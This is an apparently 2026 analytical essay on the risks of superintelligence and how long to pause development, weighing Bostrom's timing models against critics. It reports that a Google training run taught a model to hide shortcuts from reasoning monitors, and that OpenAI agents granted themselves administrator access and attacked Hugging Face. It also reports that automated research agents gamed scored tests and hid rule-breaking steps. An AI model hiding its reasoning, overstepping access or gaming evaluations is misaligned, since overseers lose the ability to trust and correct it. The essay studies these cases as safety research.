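The investigators could learn about the agents' aims because today's models write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language before they act. OpenAI tries not to train its models on this reasoning. A training run at Google shows what can happen when a developer does train on it.

The run accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. (A shortcut here means getting a good score without properly doing the task.) *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

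Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of training, and that this number rose in proportion to the signs of shortcuts in its solutions. By the end it would have taken about 126. The number it didn't mention in its reasoning would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen from 89 to about 80, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the training was working.

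Training rewarded the model for high scores and punished it for certain words, so it learned to get high scores without using those words. It need not have planned to deceive anyone. Even so, this makes it harder to judge a superintelligence by its visible behavior, because the signs of a problem can disappear while the problem gets worse.

The finding comes from a small run that Google did not use for any released model. Even at the end, the model mentioned most of its shortcuts. In a comparable run without the pressure on its reasoning, it kept mentioning them about as often as before, so developers can avoid this mistake. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the example to explain why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. It also reports that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it. Nobody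 knows whether a much more capable system would still need to write its reasoning in words people can read, or whether it would behave the same way in a test it recognized.

### Can developers see and fix what is inside?

*AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023), written when GPT-4 was the most capable model available, argues that hidden bad intentions should not survive training. It compares AI developers to parents, who cannot see inside a child's brain and can shape the child only by example, reward and punishment. Even so, most people turn out reasonably decent. AI developers are in a much better position, because a neural network is a computer program and they can read and change every number in it.

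They make those changes mainly through gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly calculates how to adjust each connection in the network to improve its score, then makes a small adjustment. Belrose argued that gradient descent is "almost impossible to trick," because everything the AI computes is part of that calculation. A secret plan to kill the user would not help an AI earn better ratings from people, so gradient descent, which favors simple solutions that score well, would tend to remove it.

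This is a good argument about plans that don't improve the score, but gradient descent strengthens shortcuts because they do improve it. In Google's run, gradient descent reduced the words that the penalty targeted, as it was set up to do, but the penalty targeted the wrong thing. Belrose was right about how powerful gradient descent is, but it optimizes whatever developers measure, which may not be what they want.

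Someone can read every number in a network without understanding it. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, only 20% of the researchers asked about this thought that users of leading AI systems in 2028 would probably be able to know the true reasons for the systems' choices. METR's investigators inferred the agents' motives from transcripts.

Belrose thought almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from sudden jumps in capability, which leave people little time to notice and correct a fault. In 2023, Belrose expected progress to be gradual by default. But recursive self-improvement, which Pachocki now considers a real prospect, could produce a sudden jump. So someone who accepts Belrose's reasoning has more cause for concern in 2026 than in 2023.

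A risk close to zero is hard to reconcile with this evidence, at least for a superintelligence built with today's methods. Those methods produce models that knowingly break their developers' rules, and training can make the violations harder to see. But near-certainty of disaster is also hard to support, because the agents kept to some limits and mostly reasoned openly, and researchers at both companies found the faults and could study them. The evidence leaves a lot of room for judgment between those extremes.

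### Does the risk depend on who builds it?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something seems wrong. Amodei thinks it's a mistake to look for a single number, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Developers can never reduce the risks to zero, Amodei writes, but "with the right choices, we can make them very small."

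The Hugging Face incident partly supports this. On July 4, a few days before the attack, the agents caused an outage at OpenAI, and the company discovered that some of them had given themselves administrator access to a shared system. It paused some tests, worked on the flaw, switched to a fresh copy of the system and restarted on July 7. A new message board was running the next day. OpenAI has since said that agents had been using such boards in training since May. A more cautious company would probably have waited longer, and might have prevented the attack.

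But a model that is prevented from breaking in may still try to. Researchers told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Security gives developers time to discover a bad goal in a system they can contain, but they may not be able to contain a superintelligence, so they may have to get its goal right beforehand.

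Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who writes about AI risk, raises a related objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He agrees that careless developers can make the danger much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful work will be enough for superintelligence. Mowshowitz says Amodei has to believe this because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy of racing at the frontier to set a good example there. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate."

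The claim may be true even though Amodei needs it to be. The disagreement is about how much risk would remain if a developer did everything well. Suppose a careless developer would face a 30% chance of catastrophe. If careful work could reduce that to 1%, Amodei would be right that conduct matters more than anything else. If careful work with today's methods could only reduce it to 20%, care would still remove a third of the risk, but no company would have good grounds for going ahead.

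Safeguards that work on current models are weak evidence for the lower figure, because people can still catch and retrain a current model when the safeguards fail. Amodei writes that Anthropic "would stop" if it ever came to believe it could not build AI safely. He also thinks AI companies need to slow down to work safely. If he is right, the danger from a superintelligence depends partly on how fast its developers are moving, and an estimate made for a careful company with plenty of time would be too low for a company in a race.

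## How much risk would justify how long a wait?

People who agree on the probability of catastrophe and on how fast careful work would lower it could still disagree about how long to wait. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a good superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. Each year of delay would make the launch safer, but the people who die that year would never benefit from superintelligence.

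The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written influential papers on both sides of this trade-off. In 2003 he concluded that safety matters far more than speed, and in 2026 that very long waits are seldom worthwhile. The conclusions differ mainly because he counted potential future people in the first paper and only existing people in the second.

### If every future generation counts

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) opens with an apparent case for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has roughly ten trillion stars. If humanity could settle it and ten billion people could live around each star, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

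Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. Suppose, for simplicity, that humanity's future could last a billion equally good years. A delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of that future. Extinction would lose all of it, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is also worth 1% of it. This is why Bostrom claims that one percentage point less risk is worth a delay of over 10 million years. By the same reasoning, a ten-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one in 100 million. Bostrom told utilitarians, who want to produce as much well-being as possible, to make reducing such risks "priority number one, two, three and four."

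This is an impersonal view, which counts everyone who might ever live. A person-affecting view counts only what happens to particular people, such as those alive now. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that someone with a person-affecting view cannot simply put safety first, because people who die of old age during a delay lose everything they might have gained. He did not try to work out how long such a person should wait.

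### If only people alive today count

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out how long a wait a given level of risk would justify. In answer to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies," since aging will kill everyone now alive.

He therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. He rejects the popular comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing. The operation might kill the heart patient immediately, but the disease will do so before long, and success would bring many more years of better health. The patient might also postpone the operation to look for a more skillful surgeon, at the risk of dying first.

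Bostrom's simplest model allows only two choices, launching a superintelligence now or never. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left to live, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Let x be the chance of failure. Launching raises average life expectancy if

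(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Even a 3% chance of living 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 that people have already.

The 97% figure depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would nearly abolish aging. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the highest tolerable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The model also assumes that failure would be no worse than death. A commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that a near miss might leave most people alive in permanent servitude. If a failed launch were as bad for people as a successful one would be good, the highest tolerable risk would fall from 97% to about 49%.

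Another commenter pointed out that the same arithmetic would favor killing 97% of humanity to give everyone else 1,400 years of life. Bostrom answered that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting a technology go ahead, and that such a lottery would leave survivors and victims extremely unequal. Those distinctions are fair, but the example still shows that a gamble can be unacceptable even if it raises average life expectancy. Bostrom agrees that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading.

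### When waiting stops paying

Superintelligence could be launched later, rather than now or never, so Bostrom next models when to launch it. If safety research reduces the probability that a launch would cause catastrophe by 10% of its current value each year, a 50% probability would fall to about 45% in the first year.

Waiting one more year has two benefits for the average person. It makes the launch safer, which is worth 0.1P × 1,400 years of life, and it guarantees one more year before the gamble. But the person has a 1-in-40 chance, or 2.5%, of dying during that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − P. That costs 0.025 × (1 − P) × 1,400 years. Dividing everything by 1,400, waiting stops paying when

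0.1P + 1/1,400 = 0.025 × (1 − P)

When P is 50%, the left side is about 5.1% and the right side is 1.25%, so the benefit of waiting another year is about four times the loss. As P falls, the benefit shrinks and the loss grows, and the two are equal when P is about 19%. P takes about nine and a half years to fall from 50% to that level. Waiting that long gives an average life expectancy of roughly 900 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch. About a fifth of the people alive at the start die during the wait, and the launch still has almost a one-in-five chance of killing everyone else.

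Slower safety research can either lengthen or shorten the best wait. If research removed 90% of the risk each year, someone starting at 50% risk would need to wait less than two years. If it removed only 1% a year, waiting would be worthwhile only at risks above about 69%, so someone starting at 50% should launch immediately. The model gives this seemingly perverse result because it counts only people alive now, nearly all of whom would die before the research helped them much. Long waits make sense in the model when the initial risk is very high and research is slow but not hopeless. At 99% risk and 1% progress a year, the best wait is 35 years.

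The model probably overstates the harm of a short delay. Bostrom gives everyone the same 2.5% yearly chance of death because that produces an average of 40 remaining years. That is over three times the real rate, since most deaths come late in life and only about 0.8% of the population dies each year. With a rate of 0.8%, waiting is worthwhile until P falls to about 7%, which takes 20 years if P starts at 50%. The true answer lies between nine and a half and 20 years, because today's population would age during the wait and die at a rising rate.

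A similar equation applies to people who count every future generation. For them, the main danger of waiting is that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, will destroy humanity before a superintelligence can help prevent it. Bostrom describes a 2021 model by D. Binder that balances this background risk against the risk of the launch. The best time to launch is when the yearly percentage growth in humanity's chance of surviving the launch falls to the level of the yearly background risk. If the background risk is 0.1% a year and the launch risk, P, falls by a tenth each year, this happens when 0.1P = 0.001 × (1 − P), at a P of about 1%.

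The table compares these cases, always assuming that research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

| Who counts | Yearly danger during the wait | Launch when P reaches | Wait if P starts at 50% | Wait if P starts at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People alive now** | 2.5% chance of dying (Bostrom's assumption) | 19% | 9.5 years | None |
| **People alive now** | 0.8% chance of dying (current death rate) | 7% | 20 years | None |
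| **All future generations** | 1% chance of extinction from other causes | 9% | 17 years | None |
| **All future generations** | 0.1% chance of extinction from other causes | 1% | 39 years | 16 years |

Counting future generations therefore justifies very long waits only if humanity is fairly safe from other dangers. Someone who counts them but puts the risk to humanity from those dangers at 1% a year should accept a higher risk from launching superintelligence than someone who cares only about people alive now and uses the actual death rate.

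The figures in Bostrom's 2026 paper, which many people read as a case for speed, imply a wait of almost a decade for anyone who puts the initial risk at 50%. That is far longer than the six months that the Future of Life Institute requested in its 2023 open letter. The same figures imply no wait at all if the initial risk is 5%, a typical answer in the survey by Grace and colleagues.

### Impatience, caution and the worst-off

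Bostrom then changes the assumptions about what people value. One change is to discount the future, so that a year of life counts for less the further away it is. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life 23 years away counts about half as much as one now.

With discounting, the 1,400 years of life that follow a successful launch are equivalent to about 33 years, and the 40 years of ordinary life to about 18. Success is then worth less than twice as much as ordinary life, instead of 35 times as much. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest tolerable risk falls from 97% to about 44%. The 97% figure therefore depends on people valuing a year in their thirteenth century of life as much as next year.

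Bostrom also considers that life after a successful launch may be better as well as longer, which makes people more eager to reach it. But most people dislike gambling with their lives, and few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom models this caution by making each additional year worth a little less than the one before, so a life twice as long is only about 1.7 times as valuable.

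The next table shows the best wait as he adds these changes one at a time, again with 10% progress a year.

| What people value | P starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Years of life, all equal** | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| **With future years discounted at 3%** | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| **And life twice as good after success** | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
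| **And caution about gambling** | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

These results are fairly stable. Someone who starts with a 50% risk should wait between seven and eleven years in every version of the model. The results vary far more if research is slow. With progress of 1% a year and the same starting risk, the best wait goes from zero to 29 years when Bostrom adds discounting, back to zero when he makes life after success twice as good, then to about four years when he adds caution. People who expect slow progress can get almost any answer from the model by choosing what to value, so they should not give its numbers much weight.

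The degree of caution is also uncertain. Bostrom takes it from health economics, which deals with ordinary lifespans. Nobody has much experience of choosing between 40 years and 1,400. A person who thinks a few hundred years would be plenty should take much less risk to get more.

Another possible change is to give extra weight to the worst-off, which philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom has no table for this, but argues that it would shorten the wait. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and the old and sick are also less likely to survive a delay.

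The conclusion depends on who counts as worst-off. What Bostrom calls the "full cup" view holds that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and that later years add little. The worst-off would then be young people who might die early, and the best wait would be significantly longer. Bostrom rejects this view because old age seems unattractive mainly when it brings illness and loneliness, which a good superintelligence could relieve. Even now, many old people value their remaining time highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

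The poor also benefit only if they get the treatments. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got the longer lives. Average life expectancy would then rise by a few hours, which would justify almost no risk. If one person in ten got the treatments and everyone else still had 40 years left, the average would be 176 years. Under the simplest model, a 77% chance of extinction would then be acceptable, even though nine people in ten would bear that risk and gain nothing. Anyone who argues for speed on behalf of the worst-off therefore has to give some reason to believe that the worst-off would share in the benefits.

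### What people want besides a long life

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's focus on people alive today a "deniability clause." He argues that if anyone objects to the reckless conclusions, Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström says the thought of policymakers reading Bostrom's paper gives him nightmares.

Bostrom's disclaimers are more prominent than that complaint suggests. He introduces the online version by urging readers not to fixate on the numbers, and warns that a full judgment would have to include factors he left out. He says in the paper that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because nobody can set the launch date at will and a badly run pause could do more harm than good. In reply to critics, he wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting view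 is correct. He thinks it may deserve some weight as part of a more complicated view.

But Häggström is right that the framing suggests a broader conclusion than the disclaimers allow. The abstract compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery without adding that the comparison holds only if future generations count for nothing. A reader who remembers the analogy without that assumption will think the case for speed is much stronger than it is.

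People alive today also care about more than their own lifespans. In a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit noted that they want, among other things, happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Bostrom had considered family ties and found that they roughly cancel out, since a grandmother may accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake while they may want an earlier one for hers. This reasoning covers relatives who are already alive, but it leaves out the wish for humanity to continue, which Bostrom left for a possible later analysis.

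Even a modest wish to protect later generations would justify a much longer wait. One reader recoded Bostrom's model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make the future safer for those generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rose from eight months to 11 years. Average life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the probability of catastrophe at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. The person-affecting case against waiting is therefore weaker than the short waits in Bostrom's tables suggest, because people could wait much longer and lose only a fairly small share of their own life expectancy.

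Whether people would make that sacrifice is unclear. One commenter argued that people show little concern for the distant future, since they have fewer children than earlier generations did and keep burning cheap fossil fuels. The commenter also cited research by Schubert and colleagues, which found that people did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the plainest terms. Another commenter replied that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and store nuclear waste for hundreds of years. This commenter added that any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if people now alive stayed happy. Bostrom answered that governments spend much more on current citizens than on future ones, and often leave debts to the latter.

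People who care far less about future generations than about their own families might still be willing to give up a tenth of a 1,000-year life for those generations. An impersonal view would require a much larger sacrifice. One commenter rejected it as "ghastly" because so many people might someday exist that everyone alive now would count for almost nothing. Most people probably fall somewhere between this view and concern only for people alive now, which would favor waits longer than Bostrom's but well short of 10 million years.

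### Would it save the people who are dying now?

Yudkowsky and Soares reply more bluntly in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an entry in their book's supplement. They write that delay would lead to more deaths, except that "superintelligence kills exactly the same people." They also deny that the only options are to build it now or never, and say it would be a tragedy if humanity never built smarter-than-human minds.

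Bostrom's timing model allows for a later launch, so the point about now and never applies only to his simplest model. The claim about killing the same people depends on P, the probability of disaster. If disaster is nearly certain, an early launch would save almost nobody, and waiting is better in Bostrom's model as long as research makes progress. If P starts at 95% and research makes 10% progress a year, the best wait is over 15 years. Häggström is alarmed that the model sometimes favors launching immediately at 95%, but in Bostrom's basic table this happens only if research makes no progress, and with a 3% discount rate the model then favors never launching. If P is 10%, however, an early launch has a 90% chance of saving the people who would die during a delay.

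Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that the sick have better hopes than gambling on superintelligence. Gene therapy and cancer vaccines are improving without it, and AI built for narrow medical tasks could speed them up. Doctors might also preserve the brains of people who die, so that later medicine could revive them. Bostrom agrees that better medicine would justify a longer wait. In the worked example, halving the yearly death rate to 1.25% would extend the wait from nine and a half years to almost 16. He also thinks existing methods have a decent chance of preserving brains well enough to allow revival, though hardly anyone signs up.

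One commenter complained that Bostrom calculates the effect of better medicine on the answer but never estimates how likely better medicine is. The criticism is fair, though Yudkowsky and Soares don't estimate this either. If systems well short of superintelligence could deliver most of the cures that Amodei hopes for, a pause that left those systems in use would lead to far fewer deaths than Bostrom assumes, but his figures for people alive today are closer to the truth if only a superintelligence could deliver those cures.

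### One operation for everyone

A heart patient decides whether to have an operation, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure. Nobody has asked the families either. Häggström thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence, and criticizes Bostrom for never mentioning consent.

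Bostrom told Kulveit that analyzing the risks can help the patient decide, and that the analysis is useful whoever makes the decision. That is a reasonable defense of doing the calculation. But a heart patient risks only one life, while building superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk at the same time, and different people have good reasons to choose different times.

The equation can give very different waits for different people. Suppose a frail patient has a 10% chance of dying each year and a healthy adult has a 0.5% chance, and that these figures stay constant. Suppose also that the risk P starts at 50% and research removes 10% of it each year. The frail patient should want a launch within a month, while the healthy adult should want to wait about 25 years, until P has fallen to 4%. Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests conflict in this way. Only a small part of the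 world's population is as close to death as the frail patient, so Häggström's rule would probably favor a longer wait than the dying would choose for themselves.

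## What would extra time buy, and when would it buy most?

A pause is better than building only if people use the time to make a later launch safer. How much safer depends on what they do with the time, and probably also on when they pause. A year spent studying GPT-4 is unlikely to be worth the same as a year spent studying a nearly finished AGI, though Bostrom's basic timing model assumes that safety research removes the same share of the remaining risk every year.

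### Staying within the safe range

Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, describes the task with a simple model. An AI developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far, and its safety range extends up to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The developer avoids disaster as long as its frontier stays within its safety range.

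Safety progress extends the range of AI capabilities that can be developed safely. Risk evaluation, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, tracks how close the frontier is to the edge of that range. Capability restraint is the ability to stop or change direction when the frontier gets too close. Carlsmith compares the situation to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that can melt the slime harmlessly and a flashlight, currently a weak one, that helps them find it. But neither is much use unless they can stand still while the lamp melts the slime.

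A pause by itself only halts the development of superintelligence. If nobody works on safety in the meantime, the same dangers will be there when development resumes.

Much safety research is of little use to a developer that cannot stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a large part of the field is devoted to detecting danger. A developer that learns its next system would be unsafe gains little if competition forces it to go ahead anyway. So a race leaves less time for safety research and also makes some of it less useful.

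Carlsmith acknowledges that the model leaves out a lot. It puts all abilities on one scale, although a real system may be excellent at hacking and poor at long-term planning. It also treats safety as a yes-or-no matter. Carlsmith suggests choosing an acceptable chance of failure and calling everything below it safe, but then the range depends on who chooses. A developer that accepts a 10% chance of catastrophe will have a wider range than one that accepts only 1%, even if they agree on all the science.

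### Twice the speed, half the time

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if racing makes AI progress twice as fast, researchers have only half as much time to work with the systems at each level of capability before more capable ones arrive.

Suppose it takes ten months of work with one generation of AI to make the next one safe. If a new generation arrives every year, researchers have two months to spare. If one arrives every six months, they fall four months further behind with each one, and after three generations they are a year behind.

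A developer could try to catch up by putting twice as many people or AI agents on safety. That works for tasks that researchers can divide up, but not for a series of experiments in which each depends on the result of the last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect fierce competition to push people and AI systems toward making models more capable instead. Carlsmith notes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that even if AI systems do all the alignment work, it still matters how much time they have.

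Laws and institutions are even harder to speed up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several problems that better machine learning cannot solve by itself, such as keeping AGI away from people who would misuse it, and reaching an agreement between the United States and China so that the loser of a race has less reason to start a war. Passing a good law takes time, especially in a democracy, where the public should have a chance to debate it. A race also encourages developers to keep their work secret, which makes it harder for the public to hold them to account. AI can help a little, since there is some evidence that language models improve political discussion, but it cannot make a parliament or a rival government quickly trust a new arrangement.

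Governments may not use the extra time, though. More than three years after the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, employees of the leading AI companies were still asking the US government to help develop the basic tools for a slowdown.

### Do researchers need better models first?

Slowing development would give researchers more time with every generation of models. If development stopped completely, they would have unlimited time but only one generation to study, and it may be too weak for them to learn what they need to know.

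Alignment research may depend on capable models, both because findings about weak systems may not apply to strong ones and because strong systems can help do the research. Opponents of a pause were already making the first argument in 2023, when a pause would have left researchers with GPT-4 or something weaker. They pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on. Most of the field worked on theory in those years and, in the opponents' view, achieved very little.

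Amodei agrees with them about 2023. Models could not yet act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria." He thinks the situation is completely different now, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

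Two developments changed Amodei's mind about the pace. One is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly through recursive self-improvement. The other is the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

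The evidence from 2026 supports his view that researchers can learn things from current models that they couldn't from GPT-4. For example, they couldn't have watched GPT-4 recruit hundreds of copies of itself for a break-in. But his argument is weaker against the 2023 letter as a whole, because nobody needed a better model to write the shared safety rules it called for.

Another problem with the argument is that, without a limit, it always justifies waiting for better research subjects, because next year's models will always resemble a superintelligence more closely than this year's do. At some point the danger of having the next model outweighs what researchers could learn from it. Amodei thinks we are close to that point, at least for development at full speed. In November, he still called a pause undesirable, but wrote that developers should slow down for "this most treacherous stretch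 of the journey."

Others doubt that a year or two would be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland responds on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a group that models how AI progress might unfold. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI helps with the safety research. The disagreement is partly about the goal. If two extra years cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 8%, they would greatly reduce the risk, as Amodei says, but not make it very small, as Lifland wants. Neither of them shows how much a year of research would reduce the risk, and nobody has measured it.

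### Bostrom's case for a late pause

In a more elaborate version of his model, Bostrom divides development into phases because extra time is worth more at some points than at others. Phase 1 lasts until developers have a system they could launch as AGI, so researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. In phase 2, developers have the system but hold it back from general use. Researchers can run it under restrictions, look for ways it might fail, and get its help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress, which he calls a "safety windfall," until they have solved the easier problems.

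| Stage | How long it lasts | Safety progress |
|---|---|---|
| **Phase 1: before AGI** | Depends mostly on technical difficulty and competition | Moderate |
| **Phase 2a: AGI exists** | Weeks to months | Very fast |
| **Phase 2b** | About a year | Fast |
| **Phase 2c** | Several years | Moderate again |
| **Phase 2d** | Indefinitely | Very slow |

Suppose, for illustration, that launching as soon as AGI exists carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. Three months of phase 2a halve the risk to 20%, and a year of phase 2b cuts it by a further 30%, to 14%. After that, research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. With the death rate in Bostrom's basic model, waiting for progress at that rate is worthwhile only while the risk is above 19%, so the developer should launch after 15 months. If research had removed 10% of the remaining risk each year from the start, the best wait would have been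 about seven years, and the risk at launch would have been higher than 14%.

For many combinations of risk and progress, Bostrom finds that the best pause in phase 2 lasts between a few months and a few years. In some of these cases, speeding up phase 1 is also worthwhile because researchers reach the productive period sooner.

Hurrying through phase 1 conflicts with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument because it leaves less time with every earlier generation of systems. Bostrom can accept that loss because he assumes that researchers will learn much faster once they have the real system. But they may need methods developed on earlier systems to study it safely. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before anyone had decided to release them. If a far more capable system did something similar, it could cause a catastrophe during the pause. Bostrom recognizes that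 systems close to AGI could make the world more dangerous, and treats this as a reason to keep the late pause short. It could equally be a reason to pause earlier, with a system that developers can still contain.

Another reason the pause is short is that Bostrom leaves out future generations and assumes a high death rate. At the actual rate, the developer in the example should wait about seven years longer, until the risk is below 7%. Carlsmith estimates that delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year. The higher figure is roughly the yearly risk of death for people alive now, and the lower figure is roughly the yearly risk that something other than AI destroys civilization. In the example, the risk is still falling by 1.4 points a year when Bostrom's assumptions favor a launch. Carlsmith gives a lot of weight to future generations and concludes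 that a wise and well-coordinated world would delay superintelligence for at least a few years, and possibly much longer.

### Recognizing the moment

Advice to pause late is useful only to people who can tell when that point has come. Bostrom's model has a clear line between the two phases, but he admits that there may be no single moment when anyone launches a superintelligence. Developers may also disagree about whether a system they already have counts as AGI, because its abilities will be uneven.

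Faster progress makes a pause harder to time. Suppose a developer plans to stop when it is six months away from a dangerous system. If its AI agents then triple the speed of research, it has only two months left, and a safety evaluation that takes three months will finish too late. Pausing too early is also risky. Bostrom warns that people may decide the pause was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help.

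Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, knowing the edge is somewhere nearby, and slowing from 90 kilometers per hour to about 50. He repeats his view that the only sensible response is to stop the car. The comparison accurately reflects how little developers can see. But a driver loses almost nothing by stopping and can wait for the fog to clear by itself. AI developers who stop have to reduce their uncertainty through research, and if Amodei is right about 2023, they could not have reduced it much then.

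Safety tests could help developers decide when to launch. Bostrom adds them to his model by supposing that nobody knows the chance that a new system would cause a catastrophe, which could be anything from 1% to 99%. A system with a 20% chance of causing one fails a test 20% of the time. Under these conditions, developers should launch early if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it fails, rather than fix a launch date in advance.

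Such tests are good at exposing terrible systems. A system whose risk stayed at 95% would pass five tests in a row only about once in three million tries. The tests are much worse at telling a 10% risk from a 20% risk, since a system with a 10% risk would pass all five 59% of the time and one with a 20% risk would pass 33% of the time. These figures also depend on the assumption that a more dangerous system fails more often. A misaligned system that recognized the tests might behave well until they were over, in which case the worst systems could pass most easily.

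Carlsmith doubts that people should think in terms of one pause. In a better arrangement, developers would have to meet a safety standard before moving to each new level of capability, and the standard could change as people learned more. This would remove the need to identify the right moment for a pause in advance, but someone would still have to judge whether each system met the standard.

A waiting period is a crude version of this idea that requires even less judgment, because it applies to every significantly more capable model, whether or not anyone has noticed a danger. In November 2026, Amodei proposed a law that would stop companies from using such a model to improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

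But the delays are small. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the longer waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that Anthropic's 14-day period would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept the rule throughout. Häggström supposes that there will be six more generations of Anthropic's models once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waiting periods would add up to 12 weeks, far less than the year or two that Amodei thinks would be so valuable.

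### Can AI do the safety work?

A short delay could still be worth a lot if AI systems did years of research in a few months, and there is some evidence that they can already do part of the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten faults in small AI models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying harmful requests.

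For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed and tried training methods, and could see each other's results. A separate program scored every method on three to five tests and rejected any that made the model significantly less capable. The agents never saw the questions in these tests, and the researchers kept one more test completely hidden from them.

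The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. The top method for each fault also beat the untrained model on the hidden test, and the methods the researchers selected kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. On each of the seven, the best AI method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human ideas closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

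The comparison favors the agents because the humans had to submit their ideas without trying them out, while each winning AI method was the best of about 150. Still, running 150 experiments over a weekend is what a developer would want from automated researchers. The agents also did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea, so they did not seem to need that guidance.

These problems all had a score, which makes research much easier to automate. In Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, an earlier study of another problem with a clear score, agents almost matched a model trained on correct answers, at a cost of about $18,000. No one has a score for whether a superintelligence would remain aligned once it could take over. Chen and colleagues cite a warning by Bowkis and others that automated researchers can be dangerous on problems like this, because people may not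 notice the AI's mistakes.

Some agents cheated even when their work was scored. The researchers detected and excluded cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier result, and others built training data to imitate the tests or hid a step that broke the rules. The researchers could catch this because they had decided in advance what counted as cheating. Cheating would be harder to catch in a theoretical argument that a new kind of system is safe.

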